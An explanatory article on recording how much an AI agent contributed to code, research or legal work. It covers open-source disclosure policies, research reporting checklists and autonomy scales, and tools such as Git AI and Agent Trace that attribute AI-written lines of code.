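# Recording how much of a work product an AI agent contributed, so that human reviewers can scale their scrutiny

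## Why reviewers ask what an AI agent did

A contribution record is a stored statement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system did in making a work product, such as a code change, a research paper or a court filing. It may be a line in a software project's history, a sentence in a cover note, a declaration to a judge, or a log that a program keeps automatically. When a human author makes the statement, it is called a disclosure. AI agents are programs built on language models that can carry out many steps of a task on their own. Contribution records have become common because these agents now write code, research and legal documents alongside people. Reviewers often cannot tell which parts the agent did and which parts a person did.

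Reviewers used to approve work partly on its appearance. A tidy code change with tests and a clear explanation took work to make, so a reviewer could treat it as a sign that somebody had understood the problem. An agent can produce an equally tidy change in minutes, even if nobody has understood the problem, and people cannot check changes that quickly. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a participant on the forum of the software company Modular argued that AI has reduced the effort of submitting work far more than the effort of reviewing it. The maintainers of the open-source game engine Godot (2026) called the review of proposed changes their largest bottleneck.

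### How a change gets into a software project

Much of the vocabulary for these records comes from software projects, which have argued about them in public. Most of these projects use Git, a version-control system that stores every saved state of a project. A developer saves work as a commit, which is a set of changes with an author's name and a message describing them. The message may end in trailers, structured lines such as "Assisted-by:" or "Co-authored-by:" that software can search and count. To get commits into someone else's project, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them, usually on the hosting site GitHub. The pull request has a description at the top, a discussion thread, and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, called the diff. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it.

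In code review, a reviewer reads a proposed change before it is merged, asks questions, requests changes, and then approves or rejects it. Review is meant to find defects before users do. It also spreads knowledge, since the reviewer learns how the new code works and newcomers learn the project's conventions. Finally, it establishes who is responsible. After approval, two people have put their names to the change, so anyone who later finds a fault knows whom to ask.

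Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, list the assumptions of traditional open-source work: a human author understands the patch, somebody can vouch for its authorship, and the contributor's effort will justify the reviewer's scarce attention. Coding agents weaken each of these assumptions. Miguel de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, describes contributors who paste a maintainer's review comments into a chatbot and paste back its output. A reviewer who writes a careful explanation to such a contributor may not discover until several rounds later that nobody has learned from it.

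### Ghostty's disclosure rule

Mitchell Hashimoto created Ghostty, a terminal emulator (a program for typing commands to a computer), and maintains it in his free time. In August 2025 he began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in their pull requests. He explained the background in *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, an interview by SpecStory, a company that is building a product to store AI coding sessions. He said that before AI he might see one bad pull request in six months, but that it now felt like one every other week, and too many looked fine until he reviewed them.

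Bulatov's *Add a "mandatory PR contents" section in the contribution docs* paraphrases the rule for the code editor Zed. Contributors had to disclose any AI help and its extent, for instance documentation only or code as well, and to say if an AI was writing their replies to reviewers. They did not have to mention trivial tab-completion, where the editor finishes a keyword or a short phrase.

Hashimoto wanted disclosure because it would help maintainers "assess how much attention to give a PR" (pull request). He likes to coach inexperienced contributors until their changes are ready to merge, though he isn't obliged to, and he saw no point in doing that for a machine.

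This is a reason to give some changes *less* attention. Others favor disclosure for the opposite reason. As Hora and colleagues describe the debate, supporters want it to prompt reviewers to look harder at code that its submitter may not fully understand. The two reasons are compatible, because a maintainer can sensibly put less effort into helping a beginner and more into checking the code. But an "AI-assisted" label at the top of a pull request does not determine how a maintainer will respond, and a tired maintainer may cut back on both.

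On 22 January 2026 Hashimoto tightened the policy. In *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026), he argued that agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions. Writing a bad change had once taken enough work to limit how many arrived. He estimated that bad submissions had increased at least tenfold. The new policy let outsiders use AI only for bugs or features that the maintainers had already accepted as issues. He would close any other AI-generated pull request at once and ban people who submitted bad AI-generated work. He added that many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI daily and that he had no objection to the tools.

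One commenter suggested that contributors should name the model as well as the tool. Hashimoto replied that he mostly wanted to know that AI was used and did not much care which model. He planned to require full transcripts of AI sessions that he could match to the diff, once enough tools supported it. He had told SpecStory that a ticked "AI used" box was too little. He wanted to see the contributor's own thinking in the prompts, decisions and corrections.

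By spring 2026, Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* had dropped the special condition about accepted issues, though Delve's *AI Usage Policy*, adapted from Ghostty's, keeps it. Ghostty still required contributors to state which tool they used and how much it helped, and to be able to explain their code without AI help. It had also added a vouching system. A first-time contributor describes the intended change in their own words, a maintainer vouches for them, and the system automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. According to the contributor guide, Ghostty uses vouching because AI has made plausible-looking, low-quality work so easy to produce that the maintainers can no longer trust by default.

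Vouching happens before the maintainers look at any pull request, labelled or not. Its adoption suggests that, in this project at least, disclosing AI use did not protect the maintainers' time well enough, so they fell back on knowing something about the contributor. The policy also exempts the maintainers, on the ground that they have proved their judgement, so Ghostty's disclosures cover outside contributions but not any AI-written code the maintainers add. This is a reasonable way to sort pull requests from outsiders, but it shows little about how much of Ghostty an AI wrote.

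### What other projects want from disclosure

Other maintainers give reasons much like Hashimoto's. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found that 51% of 118 AI policies from popular GitHub projects required disclosure, and they identified support for the reviewer as the rationale. The maintainers of ESLint, a code checker, want context so that they can "perform appropriate reviews". Those of Envoy, a network proxy, say the information often helps reviewers. Electron's maintainers expect more productive reviews and say they don't want to police tools, and OpenClaw's want reviewers to "know what to look for". In these statements, none of the maintainers specify anything a reviewer should do differently.

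Some maintainers see no use in asking contributors about AI use. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, regard AI as a normal tool, similar to a keyboard, and leave disclosure to the contributor. The maintainers of Goose, which is itself an AI agent, would find it odd if a contributor had *not* used one. Such policies are rare in the larger set of 281 that Hora and colleagues classified later in 2026, of which 48.8% required disclosure, 4.6% expressly did not, and 46.6% gave no guidance.

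Contribution records are also useful to people who aren't reviewing the work. A lawyer may want to trace code that a model reproduced almost word for word from its training data, because it can cause copyright and licensing problems. Records also give credit, and some maintainers object to trailers that name a commercial tool because they give its vendor free publicity. The Linux kernel's tag is partly meant to track AI's changing role in development, and researchers and managers count similar traces to estimate adoption or productivity. The tool's name may be enough for a count, but a reviewer with limited time needs to know which parts of the work to distrust.

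### From a record to a defect found

Sample disclosures from the Community Health Toolkit, an open-source project, show what a reviewer might be told about an agent's contribution. In the least detailed, the contributor says only that Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote most of the pull request. In the most detailed, GitHub Copilot suggested the initial approach, and the contributor then adapted it to the project's conventions, simplified the logic and added tests, including some for unusual cases. A reviewer who reads the detailed version might first check whether the approach was right, and spend less time on the naming and layout.

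The hope is that records will let reviewers direct their scrutiny, the time and care they give a work product, to the places where errors are likely. The record may instead become a formality. The contributor writes the customary sentence, and the reviewer sees that it is there and approves the work without any examination that could have led to a refusal. A record can make this rubber-stamping worse, because the approval looks better founded than it is. The toolkit's detailed example is consistent with either outcome, since the disclosure would read the same whether the contributor wrote the tests or an agent wrote both the tests and the disclosure.

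De Icaza questions whether AI involvement is still worth knowing about at all. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his terminal library, involve AI in some way, so a yes-or-no label does little to sort them. The early AI-written fixes he saw were not worth merging. Over the past year they have become roughly right, though many still need work. He now has Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before he reads it line by line, and he would judge contributors by whether they understand the problem, have tested the fix and can discuss it. He pays for the AI reviews himself, and he concedes that a stretched team would struggle to review this way at scale.

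Disclosing how he had used AI also led Godot to turn down a small bug fix of his. This is a single case that he reported himself, and he acknowledges that a project of Godot's size has good reason to protect its volunteers. Still, if disclosing AI use can get a contribution rejected, some people will not disclose it.

For the hopeful expectation to hold, five things have to happen in order:

1. A person or a program makes a record.
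2. The record is accurate and complete.
3. The reviewer notices the AI label, the part of the record that is visible during review.
4. The reviewer does something different because of it.
5. The changed review finds more defects.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so moderate losses compound. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time given that the previous ones did, the whole chain succeeds about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

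Project rules mostly affect the first two steps. Under one policy that Hora and colleagues cite, the maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, do not penalize AI use but reject pull requests when they suspect that a contributor has hidden it. A rule like that may produce more records and more honest ones, but it does not control what the reviewer does after reading them.

A missing record can do more harm than having no disclosure scheme. Once disclosure is customary, reviewers may assume that a change without one is human work, and so check undisclosed AI work less carefully. According to SpecStory, about half of Ghostty's pull requests carried an AI disclosure within weeks of the project's first rule, but that figure doesn't show how many of the others should have carried one.

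Reviewing differently does not necessarily uncover more defects. Reviewers have limited hours, so extra time on labelled changes will usually leave less for the rest. The shift helps only if an extra hour on the labelled changes uncovers more defects, or more serious ones, than the same hour would have elsewhere. That depends on where the errors are and how well reviewers can spot them, so the shift could fail to help even if the records were perfect and reviewers read them attentively. The benefit also depends on how detailed the record is. A yes-or-no label only lets reviewers shift effort between pull requests, but a record of which parts the AI wrote and what kind of help it gave also lets them choose where to look within one.

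## Ways to state how much and what an AI contributed

A contribution record needs a unit of measurement if it is to show more than whether an AI was used. Its writer can estimate the AI's share of the work, rate how independently the AI operated, name the roles or stages in which it took part, or list who made which decisions and who checked the results. Many schemes combine these methods. The most developed schemes come from scientific research, where authors fill in a checklist and attach it to the paper.

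### Shares of the work

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report on an online conference that they organized in October 2025 for papers with an AI as first author. They required every team to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiment, analyzing the data, and writing the paper. For each stage the authors picked one of four bands:

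- A: at least 95% human
- B: 50–95% human
- C: 50–95% AI
- D: at least 95% AI

The organizers received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. The most common answer, D at all four stages, accounted for 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more.

The evidence for that is weak. The 14.9% amounts to about seven papers. If the organizers had accepted the all-D submissions at the overall rate of 19%, they would have accepted about eleven, so the finding rests on a difference of roughly four papers. A standard significance test on these counts gives a p-value a little over 0.1, so a gap this large would appear more than one time in ten even if AI share had nothing to do with acceptance. The gap also nearly disappears under a looser definition that counts papers in band C or D at every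 stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

Even a firm association would not show that a larger AI share causes worse papers, because the authors chose how much to delegate. A researcher who knows a field well may step in more often and also start from a better question than somebody trying out an agent over a weekend. A draft's quality could also affect the AI share, since people have more reason to put their own hours into a draft that already looks promising. The conference was also an unusual sample, with few mostly human papers for comparison. Agents4Science required the AI to be the main contributor and do the coding, figures and writing, while people could suggest ideas and check the output.

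Acceptance was also a rough measure of quality. Three language models scored every submission from 1 to 6, and only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert. The models did not agree well, with GPT-5 averaging 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 4.23. On the papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores typically differed from the human scores by 2.73 points.

The bands can still help a reviewer, because authors filled them in separately for each stage of the work. They reported more human involvement in hypotheses and design, and more AI involvement in data analysis and writing, so a reviewer might start with the analysis. But a band doesn't show whether a person checked what the AI produced. This mattered at Agents4Science, where an automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions. A human co-author of a paper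 in band D for writing might have looked up every reference or none. The organizers also invited authors to describe the AI's limitations in their own words, and those answers were more useful for finding errors. Some authors wrote that many references were invented or barely relevant, and others that the AI had overstated its results or produced faulty code.

A more basic problem with percentages is that they have to be percentages *of* something. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a study of recent AI-assisted results in information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression), Tian and Narayanan (2026) point out that time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give very different splits. A half-page lemma (a minor result used to prove a bigger one) may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. Contributions also depend on each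 other. A person may reduce a theorem to a simpler claim, an AI may prove the claim, and the person may then build the rest of the proof on it. The proof would fail if either contribution were removed, so measuring each contribution by what would be lost without it would give both the person and the AI 100%.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a detailed way to record collaborations with AI. They deliberately leave out an overall AI share because they see no common measure for correcting a concept, generating thousands of lines of code and giving the final approval. Software can count lines of code, which avoids some of the guesswork, but a line count measures only text.

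### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy describes how far the AI worked without human direction. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose one for mathematics, modelled on the car industry's levels of driving automation. They had built Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, and wanted to describe its results without feeding the hype around AI mathematics. They sort results into three levels:

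- H, primarily human: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI generated the core mathematics without any essential human intervention.

They pair this with a scale of mathematical significance, which runs from 0 (fit for a student exercise) through 2 (publishable in a respectable research journal) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). They use the second scale because an agent can work entirely alone and produce something trivial. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that people could clearly mark right or wrong, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered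 the question Erdős had evidently meant. The team rated four of Aletheia's solutions A0 and one A1.

Their rules for borderline cases affect what a reviewer can infer. Posing the question and correcting minor inaccuracies don't count as essential intervention, so a paper can be level A even if a person chose the topic and fixed small errors. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution, the work is level H, even if it would never have happened without the AI.

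One of their level-A papers calculates constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. Aletheia produced all of the mathematics, but a person wrote the final text because the mathematicians involved believe that only people can take responsibility for a paper's contents. Classified by who wrote its text, the paper would count as human work, even though it is rated at the top of the autonomy scale.

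Feng and colleagues also warn that mathematicians now have an incentive to exaggerate the AI's part, since it brings publicity. Authors at a conference devoted to AI-written papers may have had a similar incentive. Contributors to Godot have an incentive to understate the AI's part, since the project turned down de Icaza's fix after he disclosed how he had used AI.

Level A means that no person had to work through the argument to produce it, which is a good reason to read carefully. But it covers both a proof that three experts later went over line by line and a proof that nobody has read. A reviewer who sees only "A" also needs to know which scheme the author used, because the letter means essentially autonomous AI in this scheme and at least 95% human at Agents4Science.

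Feng and colleagues add more detail with a "human-AI interaction card" for three of their papers, which lists the main exchanges in order. One card, for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on choosing points in a network so that no two are neighbors, shows that the researchers asked for a proof of an inequality and a Gemini model gave a fully correct one. When they asked for a harder extension, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the researchers worked out the details and found simpler proofs of their own. The card links to the raw prompts and outputs, which the team suggests as a minimum for any result at level C or A.

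The card shows that the outline came from the AI and the detailed proofs from people, which a "C" alone would not show. Reviewers can also use the links to check the summary. However, the card includes the verdict "fully correct solution" but not who reached it or how. Cards suit short, clean collaborations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that other projects may not fit the format, and a week of constant back-and-forth with a coding agent would be hard to condense into a card.

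Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, use five levels in a guide for people who do research in mathematics and machine learning:

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers questions in a chat | Asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Typist | Writes code or text but doesn't run it | Thinks, reviews and decides |
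| 3 | Collaborator | Carries out a task, runs the code and revises it | Reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Follows a research plan through many experiments | Steers and audits |

This scale's column for the human role describes what a researcher working at each level ought to do, so a reviewer can't use it to learn what the researcher actually did. At level 3 the researcher is supposed to review each output, and a reader who sees "level 3" in a paper could easily assume that somebody did, though the author may have stopped partway through. Zimmer and colleagues add that researchers can use different levels for different tasks in one project, so a single number for a whole paper may not describe any part of it well.

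### Roles and stages

Rating each part of the work separately avoids some of this averaging. In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) used agents throughout the development of a language model and asked nine core contributors to rate the agents' autonomy. The contributors rated autonomy higher in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgment.

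Many journals already publish a breakdown of what each human author contributed. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, has fourteen roles, including conceptualization, methodology, software, formal analysis, validation and writing the original draft. Listing an AI's work under the same headings is easy for authors and familiar to readers. An editor who sees that an agent did the formal analysis can send the paper to a reviewer who is good at statistics. But the roles are broad. "Formal analysis" covers both choosing a statistical test and running one that a person specified, and these go wrong in different ways. As Eigner and colleagues object, CRediT also provides no method for using the record of a collaboration to work out who made which decisions.

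Tian and Narayanan use four stages, each with its own scale. At the *formulation* stage, a person may pose the question, an AI may refine it, or an AI may come up with it. The *solution* may come from a direct prompt, a long exchange between people and an AI, or an automated search. At the *articulation* stage, an AI may write the final explanation, or the authors may revise an AI's draft or write the explanation themselves.

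*Verification* has two scales, because a paper may rest on both reasoning and computation. The scale for reasoning runs from no complete check, through a check by the authors and a check by an independent expert, to a formal proof that software has verified. The scale for computation separates ordinary numerical evidence from exact certificates that others can run again. If a theorem depends on a calculation, Tian and Narayanan treat the theorem as provisional until someone has checked the argument connecting the two, however exact the calculation is.

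They also keep where an argument came from separate from whether anyone checked it. If an AI supplies a lemma and the authors verify it, the lemma is still attributed to the AI, but the proof can count as checked, whereas a person's proof that relies on an AI's unchecked lemma can't.

Two of their cases show why a reviewer would want this separation. Vincent Tan used AI agents to explore proof strategies, refine lemmas and look for gaps in papers about a noisy communication channel, and stated that he had independently verified every mathematical statement and proof in the final versions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used similar agents to estimate how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. He published code for checking the calculations exactly, but wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. Tian and Narayanan infer from this that nobody had completely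 checked the reasoning when the paper came out. A description of the agents' roles would place both papers among those where AI helped with the arguments, the checking and the text, even though the second leaves a reviewer far more to do.

Tian and Narayanan applied their scales to 24 results. People had posed the question in all 24. In 9 cases, the public accounts gave too little detail to establish how far anyone had checked the reasoning, though the authors had often disclosed their use of AI. Some authors had also formally accepted responsibility for the content, but Tian and Narayanan do not count this as a check, since an author can accept responsibility for a proof without having read it.

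### Decisions and checks

The remaining approach is to record particular decisions and checks. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026), Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies that use language models to write test materials, classify text or stand in for participants. They asked a panel of experts to vote on the items, 68 in the first round and 80 in the second, and kept the fourteen that won more than two-thirds of the final votes. Many of these cover model versions, settings and prompts, which mainly help others repeat a study.

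Two items in the *GUIDE-LLM* template are closer to a reviewer's needs. Under "degree of automation", authors report whether a person reviewed, edited or approved each output, and whether that person was, say, a student assistant or an expert. Under "human validation", authors report how many people examined the outputs, whether those people checked all the outputs or a sample, what criteria they applied, and how they settled disagreements.

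Authors decide how much detail to give. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written explanations of charts, the authors answered the automation item with "human-in-the-loop", which could describe anything from a careful reading to a glance. They then added that two people had read the generated explanations and compared them with expert-written ones before showing them to participants. With this detail, a reviewer can assess, for instance, whether the comparison would have caught a fluent but wrong explanation.

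GUIDE-LLM fits agents less well because an agent may prompt itself hundreds of times in one session. Feuerriegel and colleagues therefore let authors provide the fullest documentation feasible, such as source code or a description of how the system works. Conversation transcripts are optional because they did not get enough votes to be required.

Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, adapted the checklist for research with agents. Version 0.1.0 of their AI Co-Scientist Reporting Norms, from November 2026, has 17 core items and 5 optional ones in seven sections:

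- A. The agent or agents, with model version and any added instructions or skills
- B. The instructions that people gave during the project, with transcripts as an option
- C. The agent's contribution to each CRediT role
- D. Where the researchers agreed or disagreed with the agent's decisions, and why
- E. How far the researchers verified the output, whether they registered their plans in advance, and how much freedom they had in the analysis
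- F. Code, materials and computing environment
- G. Data protection and ethics approval

Sections D and E set ACORN apart from a list of roles. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek included section D because agents confidently make many decisions on their own. They cite an experiment in which 71 research teams analyzed the same data on immigration and public support for welfare. The teams chose different statistical models and got different results, which tended to match their own views on immigration. When an agent makes choices like these, a reviewer can't question them without knowing that there was a choice.

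A record of disagreements is ambiguous, though. If the researchers never overruled the agent, it may have chosen well, or they may not have been paying attention. Ten disagreements could come from a poor agent or a careful researcher. Entries are most useful when they include the reason for the disagreement, because a reviewer can then judge whether the researcher understood why the choice mattered.

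The agent drafts the ACORN checklist from the project's conversation history, and the human authors correct and approve it. This saves time and draws on a long history that a researcher would struggle to recall. It is less suited to section E, because the history won't show that a researcher recalculated a table on paper or discussed a result with a colleague. If the researcher typed "looks good" without opening the file, the history may record the approval but not that the file went unread. Only the researcher can correct these errors, and a researcher who skimmed the results may also skim the checklist. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek report no test of the drafts' accuracy.

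Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek's own acknowledgements show what such a record can contain. Claude Code drafted the checklist items from the authors' input, wrote the website, drew the overview figure and matched publishers' AI policies to the items. The authors read all the outputs, and one of them tested the software independently. A reviewer could use this record to decide what to check, such as the claim that ACORN complies with seven publishers' policies. That claim depends partly on Claude Code's matching, and reading the output is a weaker check than comparing each item with the policy itself.

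Eigner and colleagues go further with a "dialog report", which an AI compiles after a project ends. It includes a ledger of corrections, which are points in the conversation that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. The ledger counts corrections from human to AI and from AI to human, and the report quotes the person exactly so that readers can compare it with the conversation. Because the counts depend on what qualifies as a correction, the report includes its rules for counting and gives two totals where a case is borderline.

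They also show how a decision about what a claim means can settle whether it is true. One of their test claims was that the maximum of *xe*<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, about 0.3679, so their software refuted the claim as an exact statement and proved it as a rounded one. Only the claim's author knows which reading was intended, and the report would record that choice as human. Without that entry, a reviewer who saw "verified by software" would not know which statement the software had verified. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how often their method catches errors or how much time it takes.

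Several other proposals separate disclosing AI use from checking its output. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for reviews of research literature, has one table for what authors must disclose and another for what they must validate before AI output can influence the review. For data that an AI extracted from studies, authors report the proportion that people verified. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) links each disclosure to a type of failure and a minimum standard of evidence. It treats an AI's own assurance that an idea is new as a weak signal, and calls for authors to name where they searched and include a sample that someone checked independently. Of the 24 systems it surveys, 38% came with a method for verifying novelty.

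*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) contains a shorter set of questions, including which of the model's outputs the researcher accepted, changed or rejected, and why. Researchers are meant to use the questions themselves during a project rather than submit them as another form. The timing makes sense, since few people can reconstruct such decisions months later.

### One paper in different units

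Suppose a researcher wants to know whether free school breakfasts reduce absence. She spends nine hours reading and settling on a hypothesis, then gives an agent the attendance records from 200 schools. In 40 minutes the agent writes and runs a 600-line analysis script and drafts 4,500 words of a 5,000-word paper. It also drops 12 schools with incomplete records. The researcher then spends an hour checking one of the paper's four tables.

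| Unit | Entry for this paper |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100% AI |
| Words | 90% AI |
| Working time | 6% AI |
| Bands from Bianchi and colleagues | Hypothesis A, design D, analysis D, writing C |
| Level from Feng and colleagues, applied to data analysis | A, essentially autonomous |
| Level from Zimmer and colleagues | 3 or 4, depending on whether the agent waited for instructions between tasks |
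| CRediT roles | Researcher: conceptualization, validation. Agent: software, formal analysis, original draft |
| Decisions and checks | Researcher chose the hypothesis. Agent chose to drop 12 schools, and nobody reviewed this. Researcher recalculated Table 2 from the script's cleaned data. Nobody checked the other tables, the script or the references |

The AI's share is 6% or 100%, depending on what the author counts, and both figures are correct. The paper would fall outside the all-D group at Agents4Science because a person thought of the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues' rule would still put it at the highest level of autonomy, because posing the question doesn't count under that rule. Neither classification is closely related to how likely the script is to contain a mistake. Level 3 would mislead a reviewer who took it to mean that someone had reviewed each output. The CRediT entry is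 accurate but may be the most misleading of all, since "validation" suggests that much more than one table out of four was checked.

Only the last row shows what someone has already checked, and it directs a reviewer to the 12 missing schools. Schools that keep poor records may also have the most absent pupils. If most of the 12 served free breakfasts, dropping them could make the breakfasts seem to improve attendance. The researcher's check of Table 2 could not have revealed this, because she worked from data that the agent had already cleaned. She might have found the problem in the same hour if she had started from the original attendance records. "One table checked by the author" would describe both checks, so the entry has to include what she compared the table with.

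## Recording AI-written code automatically

Software can record an agent's changes to code as they happen, so contributors don't have to remember them when they fill in a checklist later. When an agent changes a file, the program running the agent can immediately save the file name, the changed lines, the model and the conversation. Several tools use this information to extend `git blame`, the Git command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file and who made that commit.

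### From an edit to a marker beside the code

Git AI is an open-source tool of this kind. Varadarajan (2026), in *Agent Blame*, describes another, which the company Mesa built. Both work in four steps:

1. The agent edits a file, and the coding tool reports the edit. Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code have hooks, which run an outside program whenever the agent changes something.
2. The attribution tool stores the edit on the developer's computer, together with the name of the model.
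3. The developer commits. The attribution tool works out which lines of the commit came from the stored edits and saves them as ranges, such as lines 10 to 25 of one file.
4. A viewer reads the ranges and marks the lines, either in a terminal or beside the diff of a pull request.

The tools differ in how they connect edits to commits. After each edit or shell command by the agent, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. If the developer changes a file between the agent's turns, Git AI marks the changed lines as human-written. At each commit, it combines these comparisons into a list of which agent session wrote which lines.

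Agent Blame looks for matching text instead. For every line the agent adds, it stores a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the line changes, and a second hash computed with the spaces removed. When the developer commits, Agent Blame hashes each added line and compares the result with the stored hashes. An exact match gets a confidence of 1.0, and a match that ignores spacing gets 0.95, so the tool still recognizes a line that the developer has only indented.

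Mesa set those two numbers by rule, and Varadarajan reports no measured error rates to support them. They express confidence in the match, but a reviewer who hovers over a line on GitHub sees the number next to the model's name and could easily misread it as confidence in the code. Matching by text is also difficult because many lines of code are identical. A closing bracket that a person types looks the same as one the agent added a minute earlier, and Varadarajan doesn't explain how Agent Blame would tell them apart.

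Neither tool guesses from the style of finished code whether an AI wrote it. Git AI relies entirely on what agents report, and calls guessing from style an "anti-pattern".

### A common format

If every tool stores its records differently, a viewer made for one can't read another's. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification published in January by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, defines a format that any tool could use. It specifies what a record contains and lets each tool's developers choose where to store it.

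Every record needs a version number, an identifier, a time and a list of files. It can also name the commit and the coding tool. Under each file, the record lists the conversations that contributed to it, with the line ranges that each one produced and, optionally, a link to the conversation itself. Each range can have one of four contributor types:

- Human: a developer wrote the code directly.
- AI: an AI generated it.
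- Mixed: a person edited AI output, or an AI edited a person's code.
- Unknown: the tool cannot determine where the code came from.

Here is an invented record for a 95-line file. The field "vcs" stands for version-control system.

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "3f0c8a52-7d1e-4b6a-9c25-e81f4d7a6b90",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T10:15:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "8c1f0e7b" },
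  "files": [{
    "path": "src/invoices.py",
    "conversations": [
      {
        "url": "urn:example:conversation-812",
        "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-1" },
        "ranges": [
          { "start_line": 1, "end_line": 40,
            "content_hash": "murmur3:5c1d90e7" },
          { "start_line": 41, "end_line": 50,
            "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } },
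          { "start_line": 51, "end_line": 80 }
        ]
      },
      {
        "contributor": { "type": "human" },
        "ranges": [{ "start_line": 81, "end_line": 95 }]
      }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The agent wrote lines 1–40 and 51–80. A person rewrote lines 41–50 of the agent's code and wrote lines 81–95 from scratch. The format has no separate place for human work, so lines 81–95 are also listed under a "conversation", but without a link or a model.

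To find out who wrote a line, a viewer runs `git blame` to get the commit that last changed it, then finds the range containing that line in the commit's record. The record uses line numbers from the file as it stood in that commit. If someone has since inserted ten lines at the top, line 60 of the current file was line 50 in that commit, so the viewer has to look for line 50.

The content hash lets a viewer recognize code that has moved, for example after a developer cuts lines 1–40 and pastes them into another file. But the hash covers the whole range, so changing one of the 40 lines would break the match for all of them.

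Most of the useful fields are optional. Cursor's example of the smallest valid record marks lines 1–50 of one file as AI-written but omits the commit, model and conversation. Without the commit, a viewer can't reliably determine which version of the file the line numbers refer to. Cursor also doesn't define what it means when a record leaves out some lines, so one viewer might show them as human-written and another as unknown. The format also shows signs of haste. Its formal rules accept only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject Cursor's own examples, which use 0.1.0.

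Cursor's specification deliberately leaves out who legally owns the code, which training data influenced it, how a viewer should display the records, and whether an AI's contribution is any good. The format also has no field for whether a person read or tested the code. A tool could add one in the free-form metadata, but other tools would not look for it. The "mixed" type is particularly awkward for a reviewer because it covers both an agent's function that an expert repaired and an expert's function that an agent altered.

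Adoption is still early. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) placed the format in the consultancy's "Assess" category and noted early interest from teams that want to trace changes better. At least one independent tool, *agent-trace CLI*, implements it for Cursor and Claude Code. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* explains that Cursor's dashboard, which shows the share of committed code that AI wrote, is a separate feature. The dashboard works only inside Cursor's product.

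### Git notes and rewritten commits

Git AI and Agent Blame both keep their ranges in Git notes. A Git note attaches text to an existing commit without changing the commit or its message. Notes are stored in the repository, so the attribution needs no outside database, and anyone with a copy of the notes can read it offline. Teams that use Agent Blame have to send and fetch the notes explicitly or configure Git to do so, according to Varadarajan, and the tool shows "unknown" where notes are missing. Git AI sends and fetches them along with the code. The Git AI project warns that notes can become a bottleneck when hundreds of developers write them to the same repository, and recommends its own hosted store at that size.

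The bigger difficulty is that Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history, and a note belongs to one particular hash. Developers routinely replace commits with new ones:

- Squashing combines all the commits in a pull request into one.
- Rebasing replays a series of commits on top of a newer version of the project.
- Cherry-picking copies a commit to another branch.

Each of these creates a commit with a new hash, while the note stays attached to the old one. Unless something copies the attribution to the new commit, the code enters the project with no sign that an AI wrote it.

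Git AI tracks these operations and writes new notes, usually within a tenth of a second. For a squash, it merges the attributions of all the original commits, and for a cherry-pick, it copies the attributions for the inserted lines. A rebase is harder because the developer may have to resolve conflicts by hand. According to its version 1.0 announcement, Git AI saves the attributions from the original branch, goes through the new commits in order and matches each piece of code to its earlier author, even if the developer has reordered or slightly changed it.

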